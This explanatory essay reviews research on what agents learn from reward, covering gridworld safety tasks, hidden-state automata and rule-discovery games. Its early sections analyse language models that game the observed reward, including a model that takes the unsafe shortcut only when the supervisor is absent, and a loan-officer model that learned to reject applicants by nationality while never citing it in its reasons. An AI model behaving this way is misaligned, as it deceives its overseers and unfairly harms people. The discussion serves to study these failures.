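In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward of the two smallest models rose sharply, but their hidden reward stayed near zero. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10 in two of three runs, while the third run stalled. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In Boat Race, all four models learned to go back and forth over an arrow. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and almost no hidden reward.

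The other two tasks did not reward the wrong behaviour in the same way. In *Island Navigation*, the agent has to reach a goal without walking into the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, and only one run of the largest model learned to reach the goal reliably. In *Distributional Shift*, the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava, and models of all sizes improved steadily.

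Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to exploration. On their account, a language model already understands the grid well enough to head for the nearest reward. GRPO reinforces that strategy, and the model never samples the safe one. They tried four remedies:

- *Finer credit.* A method called GiGPO compares single actions taken from the same position, not just whole attempts. It produced the same failures in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.
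- *Exploration prompts.* They told the model to value new information, visit unfamiliar areas and consider paths that looked worse. The model explored more at first, but it settled on the unsafe path in Absent Supervisor once it had found it.
- *A longer history.* Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two did not help it notice and abandon the shortcut.
- *An entropy bonus.* This rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. A small bonus made no difference to the failures, while one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

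They take these results as a sign that the lock-in is strong. But methods meant to improve exploration would also fail if the reward favoured the shortcut, and readers can check this for each task in the original environment code.

### Where exploration is the cause

Insufficient exploration cannot be the main cause of the shortcut in Boat Race, because completing laps earns no more observed reward than going back and forth over one arrow. A test in the code published by Leike and colleagues confirms that eight steps of either behavior earn 4 points. The hidden reward is 8 for completing the lap and 0 for going back and forth. Over the 50 steps that Çağatan and Zhao allowed, either behavior earns 25 points if done perfectly. (They list a maximum of about 50, which fits the original limit of 100 steps.) In their results, the untrained model that completed laps earned 24.07 points and the trained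 models that went back and forth earned about 22, both close to 25.

Completing laps is therefore reward-neutral, so training would not favour it even if the agent tried it in every group. It is the globally optimal policy only under the hidden reward, though Çağatan and Zhao call it globally optimal.

Absent Supervisor is a mixture. The code gives 47 points for the short path without a supervisor, 17 for the short path with one, and 41 for the long path in either case. Since the supervisor is present half the time, the possible strategies compare as follows:

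| Strategy | Observed, supervisor present | Observed, supervisor absent | Average observed | Average hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the short path | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Always take the long path | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Take the long path only under supervision | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

An agent that always takes the short path would get more reward from the long one when supervised, so better exploration could help in that case. When the supervisor is absent, the short path earns 6 points more, so we should expect training to teach the agent to break the rule. The strategy with the highest observed reward is to take the long path when supervised and the short path otherwise.

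The largest model seems to have learned roughly this strategy. The observed and hidden rewards differ only when the agent crosses the tile without a supervisor, which lowers the hidden reward by 30 points. Half of all episodes have no supervisor, so if the agent always crosses in those episodes, the average difference is 15 points, which matches the gap between the model's observed score of about 40 and its hidden score of about 25. An agent that also took the short path under supervision could average at most 32 points of observed reward, so the model must have taken the long path in most supervised episodes to reach 40.

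This contradicts the claim that the model never found the safe path. It apparently found the path and took it when that earned more reward. The scores are approximate and the training run had not fully converged, but chance is an unlikely explanation. An agent that always took the short path could average 40 only if the supervisor were present in less than a quarter of the episodes, and the gap between the two rewards would then be about 23. The smaller models fit the lock-in account better, because their scores are consistent with taking the short path every time, even though a better path was available under supervision.

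The models showed little competence in Absent Supervisor before training, so Çağatan and Zhao's explanation, which blames initial competence, also needs correcting here. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly −50, the score for using up all 50 steps without reaching the goal, and the other three scored close to the minimum. If these models locked into the short path, they did so after training had taught them to reach the goal.

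Island Navigation is the best evidence for lock-in because the intended behaviour also earns the highest observed reward. The agent can reach the goal in four steps and score 46 on both rewards. Before training, the four models averaged between about −2 and −8, which suggests that they usually ended the episode in the water within a few steps.

Leike and colleagues class this as a task in which the observed and hidden rewards are the same. In their code, however, walking into the water subtracts 50 from the hidden reward only. In the observed reward it just ends the episode, which saves the agent the cost of further steps. This matters as long as the agent hasn't found the goal. Suppose two attempts end in the water after two and three steps, while the other two wander for 50 steps:

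| Attempts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Water, water, wandering, wandering | −2, −3, −50, −50 | +1.02, +0.98, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Goal, water, water, wandering | 46, −2, −3, −50 | +1.42, +0.01, −0.02, −1.41 |

When no attempt in the group reaches the goal, GRPO strongly reinforces walking into the water. A single success removes nearly all of that advantage. With this reward, the agent would learn the intended behaviour if it tried it often enough, but until then it learns to drown quickly.

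The comparison with Distributional Shift supports this. Before training, two of the models scored exactly −52 there, which is the score for walking into the lava on the second step. Lava subtracts 50 points from the observed reward, so dying early was no better than wandering until time ran out. The goal was at least eight steps away, twice as far as in Island Navigation, but the models learned to reach it. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the missing penalty for water probably contributed to the failure in Island Navigation. Adding that penalty to the observed reward would be a simple test.

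The two agents that Leike and colleagues trained in 2017 provide another check. Both were small neural networks that began with no knowledge of grids or goals. One, Rainbow, started with entirely random moves, and their share fell to 1% over 900,000 steps. Both agents learned to reach the goal in Island Navigation after entering the water more than 100 times. But they went back and forth in Boat Race and took the short path in Absent Supervisor when nobody was watching.

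So broad exploration solved the task in which the intended behaviour earned the most reward, but it did not fix the other two failures. The comparison is uncontrolled, since these networks differed from language models in almost every respect and trained for a million steps, but it helps explain why the entropy bonus failed. Varying a small network's output moves the agent in a different direction, while varying a language model's tokens may only reword the same plan. As Çağatan and Zhao point out, a new path requires the model to stick to an unusual plan for many steps.

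A better experiment would first train the language models on demonstrations of the intended behaviour, then continue with the observed reward alone. If exploration was the only obstacle, the behaviour should last. Judging by the rewards, it would last in Island Navigation and in the supervised episodes of Absent Supervisor. In the unsupervised episodes, the models should gradually return to the short path, and in Boat Race nothing in the reward would keep them completing laps.

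### An unstated rule that a model learned easily

An agent can learn a rule from outcomes without being told it. *Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, describes a language model that quickly did this. The model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, was about the size of the mid-sized models in the gridworld experiments. Its instructions were to act as a loan officer, judge whether each applicant was likely to repay, and answer "approve" or "reject".

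Each application listed the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The researchers rewarded the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, whatever their finances. They also gave small rewards for using the correct format and for giving one of the two valid answers. After about 150 training steps with GRPO, the model followed the nationality rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases.

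The sampling formula helps to explain why this was so easy. With only two possible answers, the model usually gives the rewarded one some of the time already. If it gives that answer half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts, the size used here, contain both answers. Even if it approves a certain kind of applicant only one time in ten, 57% of groups contain an approval. The correct answer also always earned more, and the applicant's nationality was included in the text given to the model. Because the loan task lacked several obstacles at once, comparing it with the gridworlds cannot show how much of the difference comes from having only two answers.

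The researchers tried other rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and income, and the model learned nearly all of them. It did not fully learn to approve applicants with only a high school degree and reject those with university degrees. The researchers suggest that longer training or different settings might have fixed this. The model may also have rarely made these decisions at the start of training, which would have given it fewer rewarded answers to learn from.

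In the same experiment, the model hardly ever tried giving nationality as a reason for its decisions. It never did so after training, even though its decisions then depended almost entirely on nationality. It mentioned the applicant's nationality in 43.9% of its answers, up from 42.8% before training, usually while summarizing the application. For two applicants identical except for nationality, it dismissed a $1,090 shortfall as minor in the Canadian's case and treated it as a serious risk in the American's.

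The researchers suggest that training could hardly reinforce openly reasoning from nationality if the model never did so. Their other results are consistent with this. Training tended to make the model cite the relevant attribute more if the untrained model sometimes cited it, and did so more often when it gave the rewarded answer, but less if citing it went with wrong answers. However, the reward depended only on the decision, so stating its real criterion would have done little to increase the model's reward even if it had tried.

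## Rules that require remembering a hidden state

In the loan experiment, the application contained everything the model needed, but other rules depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the key to a meeting room starts on a hook, and colleagues post the same one-word message, "key", whenever they take it or hang it back up. The room is then free after an even number of messages and in use after an odd number. The office assistant sees every message, but nobody has told it what they mean, and it earns a reward only if it books the room while the key is on the hook. To follow the rule, it has to keep track of whether the count is even or odd, a property called *parity*.

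Here the reward favours the rule, and the agent can easily try booking at different moments, so it sometimes samples the right action. It is still unclear whether the reward will make the agent keep count.

### Finite automata

A *finite automaton* is a simple model of such a rule. It has a limited number of states and reads a sequence of symbols one at a time. A fixed table gives the next state for every combination of current state and symbol. The automaton begins in a starting state and accepts a sequence if it ends in a state the designer has marked as accepting.

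An automaton that tracks parity needs only two states, even and odd, and starts in even. The symbol 1 (a "key" message) switches the state, and the symbol 0 (a minute without a message) leaves it unchanged. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 takes the automaton to odd, odd, even and odd, so if even is the accepting state, it rejects the sequence. The automaton has to store only its current state, not the whole sequence.

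*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) turns automata like this into reinforcement learning tasks. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with some probability, usually 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step and how much time is left, but never the state. At the end, it gets a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Partial control matters because an agent that chose every symbol could produce the same accepted sequence each time without tracking the state.

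Since the designer knows the whole table, the best achievable success rate can be calculated exactly. Let *V*(*q*, *r*) be the best possible chance of success from state *q* with *r* steps left, and *c* the chance that the agent controls a step:

*V*(*q*, 0) = 1 if *q* is accepting, otherwise 0

*V*(*q*, *r*) = *c* × (highest *V*(next state, *r* − 1) over the symbols) + (1 − *c*) × (average *V*(next state, *r* − 1) over the symbols)

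Allchin divides the agent's success rate by this optimum, so a perfect agent scores 1.

A *linear probe* then tests whether the agent tracks the state. This simple classifier predicts the true state from the network's internal activity just before the network chooses a symbol. The agent never receives the true state or the probe's predictions. The *probe gap* is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If two states are equally common, a perfect probe has a gap of 0.5, and one that is no better than guessing has a gap of 0.

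A low gap would mean little if the network couldn't represent the state. Most of the experiments used a GRU, a type of recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from step to step and updates them with each symbol. When Allchin trained a GRU directly on the true states, it learned the counting tasks perfectly and kept count over sequences four times as long as its training sequences. So if a GRU doesn't track the state after reinforcement learning, the cause is the training.

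### Parity, worked by hand

Suppose the agent knows the parity and one step remains. If it controls that step, it can always finish on even, by playing 0 from even and 1 from odd. If the environment controls the step, the random symbol produces even half the time. The best success rate is therefore

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

This is true from either state, so the agent's earlier actions can't raise the best success rate, which is 0.75 for episodes of any length. An agent that has learned nothing and plays at random succeeds half the time, which gives it a score of 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 0.67, or two thirds of the optimum.

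Now suppose the agent does not know the parity. After even one random symbol, even and odd are equally likely. Playing 0 succeeds if the state is even and playing 1 succeeds if it is odd, so each works half the time. Four attempts in which the agent controls the last step might go like this:

| Parity before the last step | Symbol played | Final parity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
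| Even | 0 | Even | 1 | +1 |
| Odd | 0 | Odd | 0 | −1 |
| Even | 1 | Odd | 0 | −1 |
| Odd | 1 | Even | 1 | +1 |

Each symbol's advantage averages zero, so the changes cancel out over many groups and the agent doesn't learn to prefer either symbol.

Earlier choices are no more informative, because a single random symbol later on makes even and odd equally likely again. A choice made ten steps before the end can affect the result only if the agent also controls all ten remaining steps, which happens in one of every 1,024 episodes.

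A small model shows how learning could begin. Suppose some signal inside the network matches the parity with probability 0.5 + ε, and the agent plays the symbol that this signal calls for with probability 0.5 + δ. Multiplying out the cases gives

success rate = 0.5 + εδ

If δ and ε are both at their maximum of 0.5, this is 0.75, the optimum. There is no gain if the agent ignores the signal (δ = 0) or if the signal carries no information (ε = 0). With both at 0.01, the gain is 0.0001. The reward can therefore strengthen tracking only once the network already represents the parity a little and acts on it a little, and at first the effect is very weak.

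This makes learning harder but doesn't prove it impossible. A freshly initialized network will rarely have ε and δ at exactly zero. Allchin proves a general version of the argument about early choices, but only for agents whose later choices ignore the symbols in between. The result need not hold for an agent that reacts to those symbols. For instance, if the environment plays a 1, the agent can cancel it by playing another 1 later, which only requires remembering recent symbols.

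Theoretical work on parity also shows that difficulty depends on the learner. As *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, parity is provably hard for learners that receive only noisy averages over the data, while algorithms that see individual examples can solve it efficiently. Even gradient descent can solve it if the gradients are accurate enough and the network is a very particular one. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) adds that any proof that one fixed parity is hard to learn must depend on the training algorithm and the model.

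Part of the difficulty also arises outside reinforcement learning. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which a plain network, trained on correct answers, did no better than guessing once the sequences reached 30 bits. Training on the true states made the task easier for Allchin's GRU, because it could learn the effect of one symbol at a time.

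An agent can also fail at parity when it has nothing to remember. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, studied Nim, in which two players take turns removing counters from one heap at a time and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary shows who is winning. If every column contains an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two 1s in each column.

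Zhou and Riis trained a program to play Nim by playing against itself, as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does. With five heaps, its network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones with about 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to a little over 60% with six heaps and close to 50%, or chance level, with seven. Forgetting cannot explain this, because the program could see the whole board. Zhou and Riis point out that covering a small part of a Nim position can remove all information about who is winning. Similarly, an assistant that misses one "key" message has no information about whether the room is free.

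### Better optimizers and more practice

Allchin first trained agents with A2C, a simple method that reinforces actions according to how far the reward exceeded a learned prediction. The agents' probe gaps were close to zero, which suggested that a reward at the end of the episode could not teach them the hidden state. Before accepting this, Allchin wrote down a test of whether the optimizer was too weak or the reward was uninformative. The test compared A2C with PPO, which takes several capped steps on each batch of experience. This version of PPO also estimated each action's contribution more carefully and rescaled those estimates.

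The agents trained on parity and on a counter called mod_3. In mod_3, the symbols form a binary number, and the automaton accepts multiples of three. Each new digit doubles the number and adds 0 or 1, so the automaton needs to store only the remainder after division by three. The formula for *V* gives a best success rate of about 0.69. Random play succeeds at a rate of 0.33, so its score, as a fraction of the best rate, is about 0.48. Allchin also varied whether every action in an episode received equal credit for the reward or later actions received more.

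| Training method | Parity, score | Parity, probe gap | mod_3, score | mod_3, probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | n/a | 0.48 | n/a |
| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, more credit for later actions | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, more credit for later actions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

PPO raised both the score and the probe gap, so Allchin dropped the original conclusion. The improvement on parity was partial, since a GRU trained on the true states reached a gap of about 0.48. The five runs in each condition also varied a lot.

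On parity, and on mod_3 with equal credit, the A2C agents scored about the same as the random-play row. This suggests that they had learned next to nothing and had not found a substitute for counting. Allchin instead describes them as stuck in a reward shortcut.

More training helped on only one task. Allchin gave A2C five times the original training budget and ran it ten times. On mod_3, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. On parity, the score stayed at 0.67 and the gap at 0.02. One likely reason is that a random symbol in mod_3 only halves the influence of an earlier choice on the result, while in parity it removes that influence.

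That cannot be the whole explanation, because early choices fade at about the same rate in larger counters, and PPO learned those less well than mod_3. In the table below, the last column compares each agent's probe gap with that of an agent that Allchin also trained to predict the true state:

| Counter | Random play, approximate score | PPO, score | PPO, probe gap | Share of the state recovered |
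|---|---|---|---|---|
| mod_3 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 99% |
| mod_5 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 52% |
| mod_7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 61% |
| mod_9 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55% |
| mod_11 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 31% |

The decline is clear between the ends of the table but not in the middle, where the results varied widely between runs.

### Automata that never forget

An automaton's number of states is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Whether later inputs can erase the effect of earlier ones often matters more. Parity has two states and is hard, while PPO easily learned a four-state automaton that detects three zeros in a row.

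In a *permutation automaton*, no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state. Parity is one. An automaton that records only the last symbol is not:

| Automaton | Current state | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Even | Even | Odd |
| Parity | Odd | Odd | Even |
| Last symbol | Last was 0 | Last was 0 | Last was 1 |
| Last symbol | Last was 1 | Last was 0 | Last was 1 |

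In the last-symbol automaton, reading a 0 always leads to the same state, so the agent can forget everything before it. In the parity automaton, reading the same symbol from different states always leads to different states, so every past symbol still matters. If colleagues wrote "taken" or "returned" instead of "key", the office assistant would need only the latest message.

Allchin tested this distinction on 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states, training five PPO agents on each. An automaton failed the probe test if its agents recovered, on average, less than half of the achievable information about the state. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the 50 others. When Allchin replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, 103 of the 106 failing automata still failed. The failure rate for permutation automata stayed between 75% and 87%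 for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

Permutation structure is therefore a useful warning that a designer can check for before training. It doesn't always lead to failure, since mod_3 is also a permutation automaton and PPO learned it well, and its absence doesn't guarantee success. Allchin chose the sample to include enough automata of each kind, so the percentages don't show how common such failures are among automata in general.

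Agents that didn't track the hidden state generally scored badly, so their designers could see the failure from the reward. Across the 106 automata that failed the probe test, the median score was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85. This suggests that agents on such tasks don't usually find a shortcut that earns nearly as much as the real rule, although agents in some other environments do.

An agent's score doesn't show why it failed, but its probe gap indicates whether it tracked the hidden state. On a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, the agent scored 0.41 with a probe gap of 0.62, so it tracked the state but chose its symbols badly. On an automaton for the check digits in product barcodes, the agent scored 0.18 with a probe gap of 0.03, so it lacked the state altogether. The first agent needs better training in choosing symbols, and the second needs help forming the state.

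Remembering a single fact is much easier than updating a count. Allchin's PPO agents learned a task in which one early symbol set a state that held until the end. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) found that this kind of memory hardly needs to be learned. They froze the recurrent part of a network at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. With a frozen GRU, the agent still recalled a one-bit cue perfectly after 128 steps, as it did with a fully trained GRU. Another frozen design worked for 256 steps. They also cite earlier agents with frozen recurrent networks that failed at counting tasks, though those agents were trained with A2C, which may have contributed. A morning message listing which rooms have owners should therefore be much easier for the office assistant to use than a string of "key" messages.

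Reward can also teach an agent to track more than one bit. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks on a T-shaped maze. A sign at the entrance shows which way the treasure lies, and the agent must remember it along a corridor of 50 or 100 steps. As the agents earned more reward, their networks carried more information about the true state. In the shorter maze, the best networks carried about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits. The sign accounts for one bit, so most of the information was about the agent's position in the corridor.

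This maze was easier than parity in two ways. To remove the exploration problem, Lambrechts and colleagues had the agents explore by walking towards the treasure half the time. The networks also had to predict future reward, which depends on the distance to the treasure, so even a rough idea of position improved their predictions. With parity, an agent cannot tell from a rough count of "key" messages whether the number is even.

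Ordinary work may rarely involve this kind of counting. Allchin inferred automata from seven real process logs, including logs of procurement, loan applications, hospital billing and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven. However, seven is a small sample, and these were simplified versions of the workflows. The barcode example also shows that some rules people use do have the hard structure.

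### What helped

*Reward shaping* gives the agent a bonus at each step for moving to a more promising state:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ rates how promising a state is, and γ is a discount factor, usually 1 or slightly less. With shaping, the probe gap reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod_3, about the same as for agents that also trained to predict the true state.

Allchin describes Φ as the value of the state under optimal play. For parity, that value is 0.75 in both states until the last symbol, so it could not have helped the agent tell them apart. The Φ in this experiment was presumably something else, such as 1 for even and 0 for odd. With γ = 1, playing a 1 from even would then immediately lose the agent a point. Because every episode starts in even, the agent could learn the first step without any memory, then the second step from a single symbol, and so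 on. The designers must know the true state to calculate the bonus, whatever the formula.

Revealing the state occasionally also worked. On mod_5, Allchin added a signal that gave information about the current state 10% of the time. The score rose from 0.50 to 0.90, and the probe gap rose from 0.17 to 0.38. When the agent also trained to predict its next observation, the score reached 0.93 and the gap 0.47. Prediction training did not help when the observations revealed nothing about the state, because the next symbol was then unrelated to the state. In the office, showing the hook on the booking page in one visit out of ten might be enough, although the rule would then no longer be completely hidden from the agent.

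A comparable change makes Nim easier to learn. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a web demonstration of Riis's later work, a network given only the current board tends to stay near chance, but one also given the previous position can learn a local rule for restoring the balance the opponent's move upset.

Allchin also gave the agent an action that leaves the state unchanged, so that when in control it could reach an accepting state and stay there. On mod_5 this raised the score to 0.89 but the probe gap only to 0.27, because the agent could now score well more easily without fully knowing the state.

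### Language models

All of these agents were small networks that started from random values. A pretrained language model may begin with some ability to keep count, which the reward could then strengthen. Allchin tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on mod_7, using episodes of eight steps and letting the model control 80% of them. The prompt did not contain the rule, and the model had to answer with a single symbol, without written reasoning. Before any training, a probe could read the state with 87% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing.

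With PPO and the final reward alone, five of six runs reached a score of about 0.95 or higher. Four then collapsed to 0.13, below the 0.18 that random play scores, and the fifth fell back to its earlier level. In two collapsed models that Allchin examined, a probe could still read the state well, so the models still represented it but no longer acted on it sensibly.

Longer episodes were harder. Allchin fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict the true state directly. Over 24 steps, they recovered only 13% to 25% of the achievable information on mod_3, mod_5 and mod_7, and the largest model did about as well as the smallest. Each figure is a lower bound on what these models can do, because it comes from one short fine-tuning run. The ban on written reasoning also matters, because a model that can write "the count is now odd" after each message only has to update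 its last note.

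## Games in which the rule must be discovered

Besides keeping count, a language model that can write notes can write down a guess about an unknown rule, choose an action that could prove the guess wrong, and then revise it. Several research groups have built games that require this. The agent knows which actions it can take but not the rules, and the game rejects a wrong move or solution without explanation.

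If a booking page keeps answering some of the office assistant's requests with only the word "rejected", the assistant may have misread the calendar, which is a failure of perception. It may have read the calendar correctly but not have worked out that the owner has to agree first, which is a failure of discovery. Or it may know this rule but send the booking before the owner replies, which is a failure of execution. All three failures give the same low score, so an experimenter has to change one condition at a time to tell them apart. Describing the screen in plain text removes most of the difficulty of perception, and stating the rule removes the need for discovery. If the agent still fails after both changes, the problem is probably execution.

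These games also differ in when the agent has to find the rule. An agent can learn a fixed rule gradually, as training changes its policy over thousands of episodes, or it can meet a new rule after training and have to work it out within a single game. An agent may be good at one of these and poor at the other.

### The Game of Hidden Rules

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison designed the Game of Hidden Rules to compare how people and machines learn a fixed rule. The board has 36 cells and a bucket at each corner. Every piece has one of four shapes and one of four colours, and the player has to clear the board by putting the pieces into buckets one at a time. A hidden rule determines which pieces may go into which bucket. If the rule allows a move, the piece disappears; otherwise, it returns to its cell.

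The researchers write each rule as one or more clauses with five parts: a count, shapes, colours, positions and buckets. One clause might send stars and triangles of any colour to the top-left bucket, while another sends circles and squares to the bottom-right one. The count limits how many successful moves a clause lasts for, so a rule can change during play. With this format, the researchers can change one feature of a rule and keep the rest the same.

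Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, started with four rules:

| Rule | Moves it allows | What the player must notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shape Match | Each shape goes into its own bucket | Shape |
| Quadrant Nearby | Each piece goes into the bucket nearest its quarter of the board | Position |
| Bottom-left then Top-right | The two buckets take turns | The last successful move |
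| Clockwise | Each piece goes into the next bucket clockwise | The last successful move |

A random move has a one in four chance of being correct under any of these rules, so no rule is easier to satisfy by luck. About 25 people tried each rule, playing between three and seven boards. Pulick and colleagues recorded when a player began a run of ten correct moves, which a guesser would manage about once in a million tries. They also trained two standard algorithms from scratch, 50 times per rule. The first, a deep Q-network like the one in Osei's cleaning experiment, played 4,000 boards in each training run. The second, REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly, played 60,000.

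People found the four rules about equally hard. The only significant difference was that alternating between two buckets took them longer than matching quadrants. For both algorithms, every rule differed significantly in difficulty from every other. Quadrants were the easiest, followed by alternating buckets, clockwise, and then shapes, which were by far the hardest.

Pulick and colleagues think the network had trouble with shapes because of how they had encoded the board. Each cell had its own set of inputs, so a star in one corner shared no inputs with a star in another. A person can see that both are stars, but the network had to learn where stars belong over again for different cells, which partly explains why it seemed slow to discover the rule.

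They then made the rules more permissive. In one variant of Clockwise, every second piece could go into any bucket. The algorithms always learned the permissive versions more easily, probably because an algorithm only needs a policy that works, and a permissive rule allows more of them. People found permissive versions of the two sequence rules harder, even though a run of ten correct moves was now easier to get by luck. This is probably because a person testing explanations needs rejections, since a move that would have succeeded anyway fits many wrong explanations. Similarly, an assistant in an office where owners rarely object would get rooms easily but struggle to work out the custom.

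All these agents lost a point immediately after every wrong move, so they never had to work out which of their actions had broken the rule. This gave them a great advantage over an agent rewarded only for the outcome.

### How the agent sees the board

If the description of the board was the problem, a better one should help. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, trained the same kind of network with two descriptions. The first consisted of eight maps of the board, one for each shape and colour, so that a red square appeared on both the "red" map and the "square" map. The second listed the pieces one by one, with the colour, shape, row and column of each. The table gives the median number of moves before the agent began a sustained run of correct ones:

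| Rule | Maps | List of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Each quadrant has its own bucket (nearest) | 421 | 696 |
| Each shape has its own bucket | 10,577 | 733 |
| Each colour has its own bucket | 12,278 | 662 |

The agent learned the colour rule about 18 times faster with the list than with the maps, but it learned the quadrant rule somewhat faster with the maps. The rules were the same, so the difference must come from the description and the matching way of naming actions (by cell or by object). Under both descriptions, the hardest rules required the agent to remove colours or shapes in a fixed order, with a special provision for when one had run out.

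An agent can also learn to apply a rule on familiar boards without learning its general form. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the map-based agents trained with pieces on only half the cells, arranged like the white squares of a chessboard. They typically made errors in 25% to 35% of their moves on these boards. When pieces could appear anywhere, the error rate rose to between 55% and 75% for most rules, and above 80% for several rules about quadrants and reading order. The agents had apparently taken a shortcut by learning which bucket suited each familiar cell.

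The object-based agents in that study took a different test, with 16 pieces instead of 9, so the error rates are not comparable. The 2025 paper does compare the two descriptions on the chessboard test, using the share of an agent's errors that occurred on the new boards. For object-based agents, this share was around 49% to 55% on most rules. For map-based agents, it was generally between 50% and 75%, but it rose to 99% to 100% on the quadrant rules, where even the object-based agents had a share of 65%. Mathew and colleagues note that both kinds of agent were given exact coordinates but never the quadrant.

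Earlier learning can make a new rule easier or harder to learn. Mathew and colleagues compared the number of moves an agent needed to learn a rule after earlier training with the number it needed from scratch. For a rule that combined reading order with the nearest bucket, an object-based agent that had already learned the two parts separately needed only about a fifth as many moves as from scratch, while the map-based agent gained little. For a rule that combined colours with a clockwise order, learning both parts first roughly halved the object-based agent's moves, but learning only the clockwise part first increased them to about 1.7 times the number needed from scratch.

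Mathew and colleagues conclude that the object description produces larger gains and larger losses, but one of their own results is an exception. On the rule about colours and clockwise order, a map-based agent that had first learned the colours needed only about 13% of the usual moves, a larger reduction than the object-based agent achieved on either rule. It is safer to conclude that agents keep habits from earlier rules, and that these habits can help or hinder them depending on the next rule.

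None of these agents could adjust to a rejected move while playing. Their input contained the current board and the last six successful moves, so a rejected move did not change this input. The agent would choose the same move with the same probability until the next training update. A language model can read that its last attempt failed and try something else.

### Puzzles that need the rule

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can discover a new rule within a single game. Its puzzles resemble those in the video game *The Witness*. The agent draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and a hidden rule determines which paths count. For example, a rule might require the path to separate black squares from white ones. The agent knows which buttons submit a path and reset the level, but it has to find out which direction each of the other four buttons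 moves it. The game rejects a wrong path and highlights the cells where it breaks the rule, but the agent still has to work out what is wrong with those cells.

The game describes the board in text, with a legend for the symbols, to reduce problems of perception. *DiG-Bench* (Battleday and colleagues, 2026), another test of rule discovery, uses only a single line of symbols, which avoids visual recognition altogether but also excludes rules about two-dimensional space.

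A program generates most of the games. It starts from a description of a rule and writes two independent implementations, which must agree about every possible path on a set of test boards. The program also checks that the rule excludes some paths and that it differs from the rules already in the collection.

Next, the program has to find levels that an agent cannot solve without the rule. If the shortest path separates the black squares from the white ones, an agent that always takes the shortest path will pass without noticing the colours. The program tries several simple strategies that ignore the rule and discards every level they solve. It also discards levels that random play has more than a 0.4% chance of solving. These and related filters removed 97% of the candidate levels and left 760. Without this check, someone designing such puzzles by hand could easily conclude that an agent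 had discovered the rule when it had only used a shortcut.

The levels must also rule out a prepared list of plausible but wrong rules, so for each one, at least one level has a correct solution that the wrong rule would forbid. Finally, a language model plays the game without being told the rule, to check that a player can infer it. Five of the 42 candidate rules failed the checks, mostly because models could not learn them.

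Ning and colleagues tested 18 models on 17 private games of 20 levels each. Each model played every game five times, for a total of 1,700 levels. Anthropic's Fable-5 did best, solving 414 levels, or 24%. Opus-5, also from Anthropic, solved 405, and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra-Pro solved 399. Twelve models never finished a game. People on the team who did not know the rules had solved every level.

The agent had 300 actions per level, and a run ended at the first level it could not solve. All later levels counted as unsolved, so Fable-5's 24% does not show what share of the levels it could solve if it tried them all. On average, it solved about five levels before getting stuck.

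The main score also measures efficiency. A solved level's score is the number of actions people needed divided by the number the agent needed, squared and capped at 1.15. An unsolved level scores 0. The main score is the weighted average of the first five levels, with weights rising from 1 to 5, on a scale of 0 to 100. An agent that solves the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 40, because (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 0.4. If it needs twice as many actions as people on each of those levels, it scores 10. Fable-5 scored 36.4.

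### What happens when the agent knows the rule

To find out whether discovery was the obstacle, Ning and colleagues wrote a rule card for each of eight public games. The card stated the game's true rules and what each button did. A language model might also do better simply because it had received more text, or because it knew the buttons. They therefore wrote a control text of the same length, which explained the buttons and gave general advice about observing and testing but did not state any rule of the game. The scores below are for the first five levels:

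| Model | No extra text | Control text | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
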